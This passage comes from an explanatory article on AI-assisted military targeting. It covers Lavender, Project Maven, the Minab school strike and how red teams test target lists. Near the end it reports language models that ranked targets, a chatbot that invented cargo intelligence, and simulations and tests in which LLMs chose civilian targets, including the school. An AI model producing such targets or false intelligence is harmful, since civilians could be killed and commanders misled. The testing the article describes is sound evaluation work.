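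But the list grew. Analysts who got 20 percent of 1,000 names wrong would put 200 civilians at risk, while a machine that got 10 percent of 37,000 wrong would put 3,700 at risk. The slowness of the manual process had limited how much harm its errors could do. The time pressure also came partly from the decision to target every junior member of the military wing. At one hour per name, the same 100 analysts would have needed 37 days to review the list. B. said he spent 20 seconds on each name, and at that rate they could have finished in about two hours.

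An army with too few analysts would save more civilians by having them check the names nearest the threshold first. If a check catches half of the civilians in a batch, it would remove one civilian from the invented list for every 29 files read among the first 30,000 names, but one for every nine among the next 7,000. Cox's experience supports individual review, since he recalled several occasions when concerns he raised as a lawyer averted a strike that would have killed civilians.

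Relying on an average also raises a legal problem. Sari argues that the duty to verify applies to the particular person selected for attack. An error rate for the whole list helps show how far to trust the system, but it is the same for the fighter and for the man who bought the fighter's old phone. Andersin, writing for the Lieber Institute, goes further, arguing that if an army knows its system marks civilians and cannot catch the mistakes, continuing to use it is unlawful when civilian deaths are foreseeable. The IDF says its analysts examine each target independently, but if they did, the officers would not have needed to defend the system with statistics.

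B. said that everyone there, himself included, had lost people on October 7, and that the machine "did it coldly". Its scoring may well have been free of anger, but by his account the people lowering the score at which a man could be killed were grieving, and others were shouting at them for more targets.

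## What do systems that nominate buildings and vehicles assume?

An analyst can look at a picture of a truck and see whether the model was right, which makes object detectors much easier to train and test than Lavender, whose scores nobody can check by looking at a photograph of the man. But the picture may not show who is in the truck, or who uses a building. A system that nominates objects therefore depends on a further step, from "this is a vehicle" or "this was a military compound" to "this may be attacked now".

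Under the First Additional Protocol, an object is a lawful target only if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". In case of doubt, attackers must presume that a school or a house has no military use. A tank is military by nature, but a pickup truck or an office block usually becomes a target only because of how someone uses it, and that use can change in a day.

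The four assumptions take different forms for an object that a camera detects and one that an army already has on file:

| Assumption | Vehicle detected in video | Building in a target database |
|---|---|---|
| Label | "Truck", from people who marked up old footage | "Military compound", from an old intelligence entry |
| Features | Pixels from a particular sensor, height and angle | Coordinates and the details in the entry |
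| Error rate | Share of detections that are wrong in this terrain | Share of entries that are no longer true |
| Threshold | Confidence at which a box appears on the screen | Rule for which entries reach the strike list |

### From drone footage to a strike list

Project Maven grew out of a demonstration in which a model put a white dot on the screen whenever a particular object appeared. A colleague of Marine colonel Drew Cukor, the project's founder, had paid a startup $120,000 to train the model on unclassified drone video, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book on the project. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the civilian-harm monitor Airwars, reports that developers used thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia for the first models sent into the field. If the label is only "truck",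 a fighter's truck and a farmer's truck are both correct examples, so training on that label doesn't teach the model to distinguish them.

US forces began using the models in Somalia in December 2017. Although the terrain should have been familiar to the models, special operators found the software useless and disconnected it. With a contractor's help, they later found that it could sometimes spot people and vehicles. During one raid, it detected someone hiding in the bushes whom every human screener had missed. Even so, Kraus reports that more than half of its detections were wrong. In new terrain with uncertain conditions, the first models' accuracy was below 30 percent and at times below 10 percent. Those figures also come from Manson's book, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), a summary of the Airwars investigation.

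Better detection would not help a commander distinguish vehicles carrying fighters from the others. Suppose 40 vehicles use a road during a raid, and two of them carry fighters. A detector that finds half of each kind will show the commander one vehicle with fighters and 19 without. A perfect detector will show two with fighters and 38 without. In both cases, only one detected vehicle in 20 is a target, but the perfect detector shows twice as many civilian vehicles.

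The step from recognizing an object to judging it a military target is much smaller against a regular army, because civilians do not operate howitzers. In 2022 the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to pass "points of interest" to Ukraine, sending 70 on some days and 267 on its busiest. The points often came with an elevation, a time and a slightly imprecise location. An officer described agreeing with the algorithm in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." If the software has found a rocket launcher behind Russian lines, a quick glance may be enough to confirm it, although the launcher could still be a wreck or a decoy. A quick glance at a pickup in a Somali or Syrian village can confirm the type of vehicle but not whether it is a military target.

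Palantir's Maven Smart System combines these detections with other feeds and intelligence records. A detection may be seconds old but contains little information. A target record contains more, such as which force occupies a building, but may be years out of date. Showing them together can make the record look confirmed when it isn't. If an old record lists a military building at certain coordinates and a model finds a building there in satellite imagery, the detection confirms that the building exists but not that it is still military.

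### The vehicle near Barisha

In October 2019 US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most US surveillance was aimed at the compound. According to Shabibi, Maven's software detected a vehicle about 300 metres away that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Manson's book first made Maven's part public in 2026.

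Helicopters hit the vehicle, killing Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Their friend Barakat lost his right arm and some of the use of his left hand. He told the US broadcaster NPR that the three were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim of harm. After NPR investigated, the Pentagon opened a second review but never released the results.

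In a test of a vision model, this detection would count as a success because there was a vehicle. Whether the attack was justified depends on what else the commander knew. A vehicle moving near a raid at night could be carrying reinforcements, but the published accounts don't explain why the commander thought this one was hostile. The detection probably affected the outcome, since the three men might have driven home if nobody had noticed the vehicle. But a commander who had spotted it without Maven might have attacked it too.

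### Somalia before and after Maven

One strike cannot show whether Maven made US attacks more or less dangerous for civilians overall. Airwars looked for a wider pattern by comparing alleged US strikes in Somalia in the two years before December 2017 with those in the two years after. Bot Mutiny gives the counts, from which the deaths per strike follow:

| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
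| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with civilians reported killed or injured | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in deaths came from the increase in strikes. At the earlier average of civilian deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, which accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 came from a rise in that average. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, from roughly 9 of 64 to 32 of 153, but this could be due to chance. If the underlying risk had not changed, a gap at least that large would appear about one time in four.

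The rules for strikes also changed shortly before Maven arrived. President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", and the administration loosened a standard that had required near certainty that the target was present and that civilians would not be harmed. It also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military relied more on contractors. Any of these changes could have increased strikes and harm without new software.

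It is also unclear how much operators used Maven. Those in Somalia disconnected it at first, so some of the later strikes took place without it, and the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes involved AI. One exception came in February 2024, after US attacks on more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Airwars reports that the technology chief of US Central Command (CENTCOM), which runs operations in the Middle East, said Maven's algorithms had helped identify the targets. Iraq's government said the strikes had hit civilian sites as well as its security forces.

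The death counts are disputed too. The Intercept (2020) reported that the US command for Africa acknowledged only two civilian casualties from more than a decade of strikes and raids in Somalia: a woman and a child killed in April 2018. Airwars' minimum count is far higher, but it depends on which incidents people were able to report. If reporting improved after 2017, that would also have raised the count.

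The headline of The Intercept's version, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), is accurate about the order of events, but the article does not conclude that Maven caused the rise. It says there is no evidence that AI reduced harm, and the Somalia data support that. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war. In 2021, a US drone strike conducted without Maven's help killed ten civilians in Kabul. A member of the Maven team said they would have lived if the military had put AI on its drone feeds sooner. A detector might have revealed people near the target whom the crew had missed, but finding them would not have shown whether the target itself was hostile.

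A better study would compare the months between the rule change and Maven's arrival with the months just after Maven arrived. Alternatively, it could compare strikes that used Maven with similar strikes that did not, but researchers would need the Pentagon's records and would have to allow for the possibility that commanders used Maven in the harder cases.

### The school at Minab

On the morning of February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), part of Iran's military. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, cites Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images, which found that the building had been inside the base's perimeter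 until a wall appeared sometime between 2013 and 2016. The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* describes how easily an internet search could have identified the building as a school.

Counts of the dead range from 156 to at least 175. A fact-finding mission appointed by the UN Human Rights Council counted 157, including 123 children. Airwars (2026) also gives at least 157 dead, with at least 95 wounded, though it last updated its record after the UN mission reported. Minab's prosecutor put the toll at 156, according to Shalev's *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (2026). Iranian state media reported 168 deaths, and the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, gave the same number of reported victims in March (OHCHR, *UN High Commisisoner for Human Rights Volker Türk statement*, 2026). The Intercept's *Pentagon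 Report* (2026), also from March, gave at least 175.

Trump at first blamed Iran and suggested it might have Tomahawk cruise missiles, but no US official offered evidence. Unnamed officials soon contradicted him. CBS News' *Iran says a girls' school was hit by a deadly air strike* reported a preliminary US assessment that the United States was "likely" responsible but had not intended to hit a school. In May CENTCOM's commander, Brad Cooper, partly acknowledged this in public, saying the military's inquiry had "correlated" the attack with US strikes.

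The UN mission went further in September, finding that two US cruise missiles had struck the school. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the mission concluded the school building was the intended point of impact. This matters for target nomination because, if the missiles went where planners had sent them, the error was in the choice of target and not in the weapon.

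The mission also found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime. Press accounts differ on which one. Gulf News quotes it as launching indiscriminate attacks, while EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) quotes it as "making a civilian object the object of an attack". The White House and the State Department rejected the mission's findings.

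The explanation of how the school became a target comes mostly from unnamed people. In September 2026 Bloomberg described the Pentagon's unpublished inquiry, citing officials with direct knowledge of it. They said military records still listed the school site as an IRGC facility. Satellite images had shown new walls and separate entrances for almost ten years. In 2019 an intelligence analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a system not connected to the main target database, so the correction never reached the planners. These details appear in a Russian-language summary by Калинин (2026), *Провал разведки и технологий*. A July reconstruction in the Iron Mountain Daily News (2026) had also mentioned an analyst who identified the building as a school, though both accounts could come from the same officials.

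According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg's sources also said that Maven Smart System recommended the site for attack on the first day. The software had cut the time spent on proposed target lists from hours to minutes, and some CENTCOM staff trusted its recommendations too much. Калинин adds that some expected the system to detect outdated or contradictory intelligence by itself. Staff cuts had greatly reduced the team of civilian-harm specialists, and none of them assessed the site before the strike.

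Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software caused the strike. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led CENTCOM, said in October that AI had helped with targeting but that he believed a person had made the final decision. This was his own assessment, not a finding of the inquiry. Bloomberg's account is consistent with his view, because it does not describe Maven as ordering or carrying out the attack.

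Human error and old data can explain much of what happened. The reported failure was an outdated label in the database that the software used, and none of these accounts describes a vision model mistaking a school for a barracks. Planners who drew up a list by hand from the same database would have started with the same mistake. They might have caught it in the hours that the older process took, but people had maintained the database for years without correcting the entry. The faster process still left less time to ask when anyone had last looked at the building.

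The Pentagon could resolve some of this uncertainty by publishing its findings. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in July that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been struck. That month, The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* cited a CNN report that the Pentagon had delayed an intelligence review of the attack. In October, Representative Jason Crow asked for a release date, and Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to wait until after the midterm elections. As of October 23, the Pentagon had not announced a date, so the claim that Maven recommended the school still depends on unnamed sources.

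### Testing records, images and sensors

A red team checking a target database would start with the age of each record. The useful date is when someone last confirmed how the building was used, which may be years before someone last edited the entry. Suppose a share r of listed buildings passes into civilian use each year and nobody updates the records. After t years, the share still correct is:

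(1 − r)^t

If r is 2 percent, a figure invented for illustration, about 90 percent of the records are still correct after five years and 82 percent after ten. A strike list of 1,000 ten-year-old records would then contain about 183 civilian buildings, even if every entry was right when an analyst wrote it. To estimate the real rate, the team could take a random sample of old records and determine from scratch what each building is used for today. It should also search any separate systems in which analysts keep notes, since a correction like the one reported from 2019 helps only if it reaches the database that planners use.

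Next, an analyst who has not seen the old label should examine a new image of the building. It is better to ask the analyst "What is this building used for?" than "Is this IRGC facility still active?", because the second question assumes that the building is an IRGC facility. The analyst should also search maps, websites and other public sources, because a barracks converted into a school may look much the same from above. If this took 20 minutes per building, 1,000 buildings would take 333 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 42 analysts. Buildings don't move, so an army can check most of them before a war starts, which weakens the argument Lavender's defenders made that war left no time to examine each person. The army would still need to do a quick check shortly before each strike, in case the building's use had changed again.

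The team can test whether the software or its users catch outdated records. The team could include 50 buildings known to have become schools, clinics or homes in a copy of the database, leave their old military labels in place, and run the normal process. If the software recommended 40 of them and staff removed only 10 of those, 30 civilian buildings would have reached the strike list. The results would also show staff how far they could rely on the software to find old errors.

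Detection models need tests in new conditions. In 2021 the US Air Force described an experimental targeting model that had seemed about 90 percent accurate but was about 25 percent accurate under different conditions. Overall accuracy can look high despite such a failure. If 900 test images came from the familiar conditions and 100 from the new ones, those two rates would give an overall accuracy of 83.5 percent. The team should therefore ask for separate results by region, sensor, height and viewing angle.

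Test results also depend on how developers choose the test images. Consecutive frames of drone video are almost identical, so if developers divide the frames at random, pictures of the same truck will end up in both the training set and the test set. The model can then score well by recognising that truck. To find out how it will perform somewhere new, developers have to keep whole flights, and preferably whole regions, out of the training set. For a vehicle detector, the test footage should include ordinary civilian traffic, and testers should record how many detections were vehicles and how many were lawful targets.

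## How would a red team run the check, and does such checking work?

The tests for labels, features, error rates and thresholds each cover one choice. Someone then has to combine the results and decide whether the army can keep using its list.

### One check from start to finish

In this hypothetical example, an army is fighting an armed group in a province with 300,000 adults. Its model uses phone records to score every adult, and the unit that runs the model nominates everyone who scores 90 or more, currently 1,000 people. In March, the unit checked 250 names from the list and found that 230 of them, or 92 percent, were fighters. In June, fighting drove about a third of the province's people from their homes, and in July a red team arrives.

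The team first writes down the judgment it is testing, which is that the people who score 90 or more are fighters whom the army may lawfully attack, with few enough mistakes among them for the army to nominate from the list. It then works out what must be true for that judgment to hold, and arrives at eight assumptions. Before running any tests, it asks the unit for its evidence for each assumption and agrees with the commander on a result that would stop nominations, so that nobody can move a limit after seeing a bad result. The limits are invented too, and the team should record who chose each one and why.

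| Claim | Evidence offered | What would make it false | Test | Result that would stop use | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 1,200 people on the training list were fighters | Files marked "member" | Clerks, medics or former members on the list | Analysts relabel 200 files blind | More than 10 show no fighting role | Supported with caveats |
| Known fighters are typical of those not yet found | None | Most came from one closely watched town | Trace how the agency found each one | More than half from one place, or untraceable | Unsupported |
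| The named person still has the phone | SIM registrations | People have sold, lent or lost phones | Confirm who uses 100 listed phones | More than 5 with someone else | Supported with caveats |
| Civilian jobs do not produce high scores | Analysts approved the features | Medics or reporters score like fighters | Score 1,000 medics, reporters and aid workers | More than 10 score 90 or above | Supported |
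| At least 90 percent of the list are fighters | March sample | Behaviour has changed since March | Check 300 random names from today's list | Fewer than 270 correct | Unsupported |
| A score of 90 means roughly a 90 percent chance | Developers' chart from March | Names near the threshold are much weaker | Check the 200 lowest-scoring names on the list | Fewer than 160 correct | Unsupported |
| Reviewers catch most wrong names | Written procedure | Reviewers only reread the model's evidence | Add 40 files of known civilians | More than 10 approved | Supported with caveats |
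| The model in use is the one the unit tested | Version log | Someone retrained it or changed a setting | Rerun the March cases | Any score differs | Supported |

The ratings show how well each assumption is supported after the tests. An assumption is rated "unsupported" if it failed a test or if evidence for it is missing, because the unit has to show that an assumption holds before anyone relies on it.

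The most serious result came from the fresh sample, in which only 246 of the 300 names, or 82 percent, were correct. The list of 1,000 therefore probably included about 180 people who were not fighters, rather than the 80 that the March figure implied. People who had fled their homes in June made up a third of the population but 39 of the 54 wrong names in the sample, or 72 percent, which suggests that fleeing had raised their scores. Near the threshold, only 118 of the 200 names were correct.

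The second assumption failed for lack of records. The unit could say how the agency had found 500 of the 1,200 known fighters, but not the other 700. The 500 may have been typical of the rest, but nobody could show it.

Three assumptions passed with conditions. Eight of the 200 relabelled files belonged to clerks with no fighting role, which was within the limit, but the team asked the developers to remove all the clerks they could find and retrain the model. Four of the 100 phones were with someone else, so an analyst would have to confirm the user again before each nomination. Reviewers removed 34 of the 40 civilians whose files the team had planted. At that rate, they would catch 153 of the 180 wrong names and miss 27. But they had half an hour for each planted file, and on busy days the unit allowed only five minutes, so the rating holds only when reviewers get the full half hour. The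 team also kept a register of the planted files so that none could go forward to a strike.

The commander suspends nominations, then asks whether he could raise the threshold to 97. Of the 300 sampled names, 90 scored that high, and 86 of those (96 percent) were correct. But with only 90 names, the true figure could be anywhere from about 89 to 98 percent. Trying several thresholds on the same sample and picking the best one also tends to overstate accuracy. The team should therefore draw a new sample from the names above 97 before the unit uses that threshold. Even a good result would not show whether the known fighters were typical.

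### People and records

The team needs a data scientist who can rerun the model and judge which differences could be due to chance. A regional specialist would know how the June displacement affected people's phones and addresses. Before the analysts relabel any files, a lawyer has to set out which facts make someone a fighter under the army's definition. Someone from outside the unit should lead the discussion and assign the ratings, because the people who built the model have a stake in the result. An analyst who handles nominations every day should also attend, because the five-minute reviews would not appear in any written procedure.

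The red team needs the records that the tests rely on: the training list with its sources, the feature list, a dated log of changes and the raw counts from earlier accuracy checks. Files on rejected candidates are also useful, as is anything the army later learned about people it attacked.

The Defense Intelligence Agency's manual says analysts should ask of those records whether the information was first-, second- or third-hand, and how the data has been changed since it was collected. The manual advises judging a source separately from the information, because an excellent source can pass on a third-hand rumour. It also warns about circular reporting, in which several reports appear to confirm one another but all come from the same original.

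### When to repeat the check

Some events should require repeating only part of the check. If the army uses the model on a new population, such as that of a neighbouring province, nearly every assumption needs testing again, because the base rate, common civilian jobs and phone habits may all differ. Moving the threshold changes who is on the list but not the labels, so the team needs new samples from the whole list and from the names nearest the new threshold. If a lower threshold doubles the list, the team must also check whether reviewers still have half an hour per file.

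Retraining creates a new model, so accuracy figures for the old one no longer apply, even if the developers changed only a few labels. After mass displacement, the team should first check the phones, the features and the error rate, and the unit should suspend nominations until the check is finished.

Conditions can also change gradually. The Defense Intelligence Agency's manual recommends periodic reviews so that assumptions and weak judgments do not come to be treated as facts over time, which is a good reason to give every rating an expiry date. The unit could watch the length of the list. If it grows from 1,000 to 1,500 in a week with the same model and threshold, either many more people have started behaving like fighters or something has changed in civilians' lives. The team needs to find out which before anyone nominates the extra 500.

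### When a language model ranks the targets

A large language model, which is trained on vast amounts of text to do general tasks, may have no fixed feature list, score or threshold. Staff could give it reports on 500 people and ask for the 20 most important targets.

Accounts differ on how close the US military has come to this. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that Central Command used Claude, Anthropic's language model, through Maven Smart System in the war against Iran. The Decoder, citing the Washington Post, reports that the system suggested hundreds of targets and ranked them by importance. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials who said Maven identified top-priority targets.

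But Maven contains many other models, so none of this shows that Claude did the ranking. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) describes Claude as a sophisticated interface that helps Maven's other parts work together, and says it does not recommend targets directly. Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026), by a scholar and former Navy intelligence officer, describes a larger role in which Claude helps planners sort information and decide on targets and priorities.

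If a language model ranked people, the red team might have no list of labelled fighters to inspect. The meaning of "target" would come partly from the wording of the request and partly from training text that the army did not choose. A request for "important members of the group" could name a paymaster, while a request for "people who carry out attacks" might not. The team could run both requests on the same files and see which names changed.

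The model could also use anything in those files, including a surname, a place of worship or an informant's choice of adjective. The team couldn't remove a feature and retrain, but it could change one detail in a copy of a file and see whether the person moved up or down the ranking. This would show the influence of only the details that someone thought to change. The model might give a written reason for each ranking, but the team would have to test that reason too, by removing the fact it mentions from a copy of the file.

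A ranking also depends on who else is in the batch. If the 500 people include only five fighters, a list of 20 targets will contain at least 15 people who are not fighters, even if the model ranks everyone perfectly. The ranking may also change when staff reorder the files or ask again. To test this, the team could shuffle the same 500 files and run them 50 times. If a man made the top 20 in 26 of the 50 runs, his inclusion in any single run would be close to chance.

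Unlike a classifier that misjudges a phone record, a language model can add a false statement to a report, and the next reader may take it for intelligence. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) relays a CNN report, based on four anonymous sources, that US forces prepared to intercept a Chinese ship because intelligence indicated that it was carrying components related to nuclear weapons. Officials called off the operation after finding that a chatbot used by an analyst had misidentified the cargo. To catch such errors, a red team would trace each statement in a model's summary back to an original document.

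AI could also weaken independent review. According to the Brennan Center, the Pentagon is reportedly using AI both to recommend targets in Iran and to evaluate whether strikes on them are legal. If the same model did both jobs, a false statement that put someone on the target list could also help get the strike approved.

The choice of model can change how many civilian sites are targeted. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 crisis simulations with three language models. All three chose civilian objects, but LLaMA-3.1 selected an average of 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation, compared with 0.90 for Gemini-2.5. An average measure of simulated civilian casualties rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones, so a test that asks each model a single question could miss the worst behaviour. Newer models have replaced these, and Drinkall does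 not claim to predict how versions adapted for military use would behave. The gap between models is still a good reason to repeat the check after a change of supplier, version or standing instructions, just as after retraining.

In a more recent test, reported in *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons* (2026), Vals AI gave models satellite images of the area around the Minab school and asked them to mark and prioritise targets. Many marked the school. Vals AI did not measure targeting accuracy in general or test the models in real military workflows, where staff would have maps and lists of protected sites. The result does show that a red team can test a language model on places whose use the team already knows. The team should choose places that have not been in the news, because a model may have learned about Minab from reports of the strike.

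### Do structured techniques improve analysis?

An invented example cannot show whether checks find errors in practice. Artner and colleagues learned from interviews in 2014 that US intelligence agencies were not routinely measuring this.

Their own pilot study covered 63 intelligence products: 29 CIA assessments and 14 National Intelligence Council papers, all from July 2014, and 20 CIA and Defense Intelligence Agency documents from 2013. The 18 that visibly used a structured technique generally considered a broader range of outcomes than the others, many of which assumed that current trends would continue.

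Only one of the 63 was built around a key assumptions check. It weighed the evidence for and against four assumptions behind a widely shared judgment and discussed what would follow if one was wrong. An appendix recorded how confident the analysts were and where they disagreed. Artner and colleagues thought the analysis would help specialists more than a senior official who wanted a single forecast. They also found a National Intelligence Council memo that rested on a questionable assumption, and thought such a check would have improved it.

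The pilot could not show that the techniques made analysis more accurate, because the researchers did not compare the judgments in the documents with what later happened. The analysts who used structured techniques may also have had more time or different kinds of questions to answer. Artner and colleagues presented the study as a model for larger ones and did not claim that its results applied to intelligence products in general.

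An experiment with British analysts comes closer to the work of a targeting model. In *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019), 50 analysts read a description of a captured man and judged which of four fictional tribes, two of them hostile, he belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population and how common 12 traits, such as speaking a certain language, were in each tribe. Half of the analysts, chosen at random, had spent half a day learning to analyse competing hypotheses. Analysts using this technique compare each piece of evidence with every possible explanation and favour the explanation with the least evidence against it.

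| | Trained in the technique | Not trained |
|---|---|---|
| Found all the relevant evidence | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Considered how well each item separated the tribes | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Used the tribes' shares of the population | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Chose the most likely tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |

Training made the analysts more thorough in some ways, but no better at finding the right answer. It also seems to have led them to neglect the base rates, meaning the share of people in each group. The technique tells analysts to count the evidence against each explanation, but not how to use base rates. A red team could make the same mistake if its template had no row for the base rate, because people who follow a set procedure may stop thinking about anything it leaves out.

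The experiment was limited because its analysts had about 14 months' experience on average and worked alone, whereas red teams work as groups. Dhami and colleagues also tested a different technique. A key assumptions check does not ask anyone to add up evidence and choose among hypotheses, so the neglect of base rates may not occur there.

Artner and colleagues review earlier experiments, which had mixed results. In 2000, structured hypothesis testing markedly improved analysts' accuracy in one of two experiments and had little effect in the other. A 2004 experiment found that analysing competing hypotheses reduced confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, but only among people with no intelligence background. In two experiments by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, writing scenarios made predictions less accurate. Intelligence agencies, however, use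 scenarios to prepare for several possible futures, not to predict one.

Dhami and colleagues also cite critics of the analysis of competing hypotheses, including Chang, Mandel and Tetlock. One criticism is that its instructions for choosing hypotheses and rating evidence are vague, which can make analysts' judgments unreliable. A key assumptions check has the same weakness if each group of analysts can define "supported" as it likes. The limits in the worked example reduce that problem, because 246 correct names out of 300 is below 270 whoever counts them, though analysts can still disagree about whether a particular name is correct.

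None of these experiments tested a key assumptions check on a targeting model, so the case for using the check depends mostly on the measurements it leads to. A red team can draw a random sample from a target list and estimate the list's error rate within days, whereas an analyst who assumes that a foreign government will survive may wait years to learn whether that is right. No one has yet tested whether discussing assumptions leads teams to measure things they would otherwise have missed.

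### Formality, blind spots and time

Artner and colleagues warn that structured techniques are unlikely to help if people treat them as box-checking exercises. They also cite studies in which appointing a devil's advocate, someone told to argue against the group, sometimes made people more confident in the view they already preferred. A careless check could be worse than none, because a commander may trust a target list more once a team has rated its assumptions "supported".

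Written rules alone do not prevent this. A congressional watchdog found in October 2026 that Pentagon AI projects do not always closely follow the department's own guidelines (Eisner, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026). The projects it surveyed included systems for recognising targets.

As a safeguard, the sponsor could test the red team by secretly adding 60 clerks to a copy of the 1,200 training labels. A team that reread 200 files would come across about ten of them on average, and if it reported none, its other ratings would deserve little trust. The sponsor should also look at what past checks changed. If a unit has run 20 checks and never altered a label, a threshold or a procedure, the checks are probably a formality.

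Another objection is that people can list only the assumptions that occur to them. Gustafson argues in *Structured intelligence analysis for the modern military* that techniques such as key assumptions checks force analysts to articulate their reasoning, but analysts with similar training may all miss the same assumptions. If nobody in the invented team had thought about displacement, it would not have appeared in the table.

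Random samples partly solve this problem, because the team can count mistakes without knowing what caused them. The check of 300 names would have found the same 54 errors even if no one had mentioned the June fighting. The team could then have looked at what those 54 people had in common. As with Lavender's accuracy check, though, a sample can't correct a mistake that the checkers share.

The practical objection is that such checking takes time. Nearly everyone Artner and colleagues heard from said that many analysts considered structured techniques too slow, especially for short deadlines, although supporters replied that using them early saved time on editing and coordination later. War adds to the time pressure. At a September 2026 hearing in Washington, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can authenticate the results (Oliverio, *AI military targeting may move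 faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026). War on the Rocks' *The Limits of Intuition* argues that analytic standards are also useful below the strategic level, and that it is a mistake to tie them to the elaborate procedures of national agencies.

The invented check would take at most about 820 hours of analysts' time. Relabelling 200 files would take 200 hours if two analysts each spent half an hour on every file. Checking the sampled names and phones would take up to 600 hours, at an hour each, and the planted files would take another 20. Twenty analysts working ten-hour days could finish in just over four days. They could do some of the work before a war, including tracing the labels and scoring people in civilian jobs. Rerunning old cases to confirm the model's version might take minutes.

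For a list of 1,000 names, the army might do better to spend 1,000 hours reading every file, at an hour each. But the sample size depends on how precise the answer must be, and hardly at all on the length of the list. If the list had 37,000 names, as Lavender's reportedly did at its peak, reading every file would take 37,000 hours, while the check would still take about 820 hours. Correcting a bad label or threshold would also improve every later nomination that depended on it, including those of people the model had not yet scored.

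The check cannot replace the review of individual cases. The invented army would learn that about 180 people on its list were probably not fighters, but the samples would identify only some of them by name. Somebody would still have to read the files to find the others.

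## Who sets the labels, features and thresholds?

The invented red team knew whom to ask for evidence because one unit ran the whole model. In a real army, an analyst may have written the labels years ago, an engineer may have picked the features, and an officer may have changed the threshold last night. To dispute any of these choices, a red team first has to find out who made it and what that person thought it was for.

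Some choices are recorded with a name, a date and a reason. Engineers make others while building the system, and these exist only in code or a settings file, though they can put just as many people at risk. One of Abraham's sources said that Lavender marked some minors as targets. Operatives were normally over 17, he said, "but that was not a condition". An age filter would have removed any minor whose age the army knew. A red team would need to know whether someone decided against a filter or nobody thought of one.

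### Israel's written procedure

According to the IDF, all its intelligence officers must follow a standing Intelligence Directorate procedure that defines who and what they may nominate for attack. A trained analyst must identify each target, an authorised intelligence officer must approve the identification, and an operational commander then decides whether to strike.

The Washington Post, which interviewed more than a dozen people familiar with the military's AI systems, describes further rules from before the war. Analysts had to confirm each finding with at least two independent sources. A senior officer and a military lawyer then had to validate the target before it entered the "target bank", the army's standing list of people and things to attack.

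These rules apply to one candidate at a time. The IDF's statement does not cover who chooses a model's training examples or sets a score, which fits the IDF's position that Lavender is only a database. But if Lavender rates people, as the officers say, somebody has already made choices that affect every candidate before the written procedure starts.

The official definition of a target can also differ from the one in the software. In The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), the military says its legal policy on who is a lawful target did not change during the war. B., the senior officer who used Lavender, said the definition of a Hamas operative was at times broader. Both statements could be true. Changing the legal definition would mean amending a formal procedure, but a data scientist can change the model's working definition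 by changing whose names are in the training data. A red team should therefore compare the written definition with those names.

### What Unit 8200 decided

The IDF says its tools use intelligence that analysts have already gathered, assessed and categorised. If Lavender's labels came from those files, many probably began as notes an analyst wrote for some other purpose, such as recording who worked for a Hamas ministry. The data science team would then have turned the notes into training examples. The source who objected to the team's loose use of "Hamas operative" didn't say who had decided to use the term that way or whether a lawyer had seen it. The analyst and the data scientist could each have done their job without thinking they were deciding whom to attack.

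Features are even harder to trace to a person. The Washington Post reports that Unit 8200's divisions each designed hundreds of algorithms, and that many of the results fed into the Gospel, a system that suggests sites to attack. An error in one algorithm can therefore affect the output of another. For example, Hamas members often used the Arabic word for watermelon as code for a bomb, and the unit's software could not distinguish this from conversations about fruit. An internal audit did check at least one language tool and found it less accurate than a human officer would have been, but no commander could have examined every feature in hundreds of algorithms.

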